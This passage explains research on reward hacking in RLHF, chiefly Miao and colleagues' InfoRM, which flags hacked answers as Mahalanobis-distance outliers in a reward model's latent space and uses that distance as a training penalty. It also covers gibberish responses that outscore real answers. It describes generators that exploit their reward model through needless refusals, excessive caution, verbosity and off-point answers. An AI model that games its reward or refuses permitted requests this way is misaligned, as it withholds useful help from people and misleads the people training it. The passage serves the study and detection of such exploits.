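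Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for exploits in a reward model's internal representation instead of in the generated text. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a short latent vector and computes the score from that vector alone. The training objective favours vectors that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information they carry about the text.

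They first collected answers from a generator before reinforcement learning, and computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their latent vectors. For an answer with latent vector v, the distance from this reference distribution is the Mahalanobis distance

D = √[ (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) ],

which measures each deviation relative to how much ordinary answers vary in that direction. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers were consistently outliers by this measure, while normal answers from the same trained generators stayed close to the reference distribution. The share of outliers was low early in training and then rose sharply.

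A simplified example shows how an answer can be fluent on the page and an outlier inside the model. Suppose the latent vector has two numbers, one for how dangerous the request is and one for how cautious the answer is. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, because ordinary answers are cautious when the request is dangerous. A polite refusal of a dangerous request might be at (1.5, 1.5), with a distance of about 1.5. The same polite refusal of a harmless request would be at (−1.5, 1.5), with a distance of about 6.7. Neither number is unusual by itself, and every sentence reads well, but the combination almost never occurs in the reference answers. (The numbers in a real latent vector have no such simple labels.)

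The faults that counted as hacking included excessive caution, missing the point, and being wordy or repetitive. GPT-4 used this list to label the answers, so an exploit that wasn't on it would have counted as normal.

The result also depends on the distance measure and the latent space used. With Euclidean distance, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers. When Miao and colleagues trained generators against a standard reward model, they found the outliers in the latent space of InfoRM, which those generators had not been trained against. The exploited model's own representation may not have clearly revealed the hacking.

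They also used the distance D as a penalty, training generators to maximise the reward minus a multiple of it. With Llama 2 7B and prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers in 57 per cent of comparisons with answers from generators trained with InfoRM and a KL penalty, and preferred the latter in 13 per cent. The gain over InfoRM without any penalty was larger on prompts about harm, where some hacking had remained. GPT-4 both judged quality and labelled hacked answers, so the two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent.

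A needless refusal is an on-manifold exploit by the usual loose definition, because it still looks like a possible answer. It is off-distribution for the original generator, much like the white duck that a frozen image generator drew for the prompt "black duck". It may not be unusual for the reward model's training data, which came from a different source and included many comparisons about harmful requests. A large Mahalanobis distance does not prove that the answer has left a manifold in the latent space, because the distance assumes a Gaussian, which fills the whole space. However, it gives most weight to directions in which ordinary answers hardly vary, and these are the closest equivalent to directions normal to a manifold.

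The opposite mismatch is also possible, where gibberish text produces an ordinary vector inside the model. Croce and colleagues did something similar with images when they matched the CLIP vector of adversarial noise to that of a real picture. Some of the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found could also have ordinary vectors. On the Qwen-based reward model, one gibberish response scored 15.56 and GPT-5's answer scored 14.38, so the gibberish can't be identified as abnormal from its score. The responses that averaged +43.78 on the Llama-based model are harder to explain this way. A standard reward model computes its score as a linear function of its final vector, so the vectors for these responses must lie well beyond those of typical GPT-5 answers in at least the direction that raises the score.
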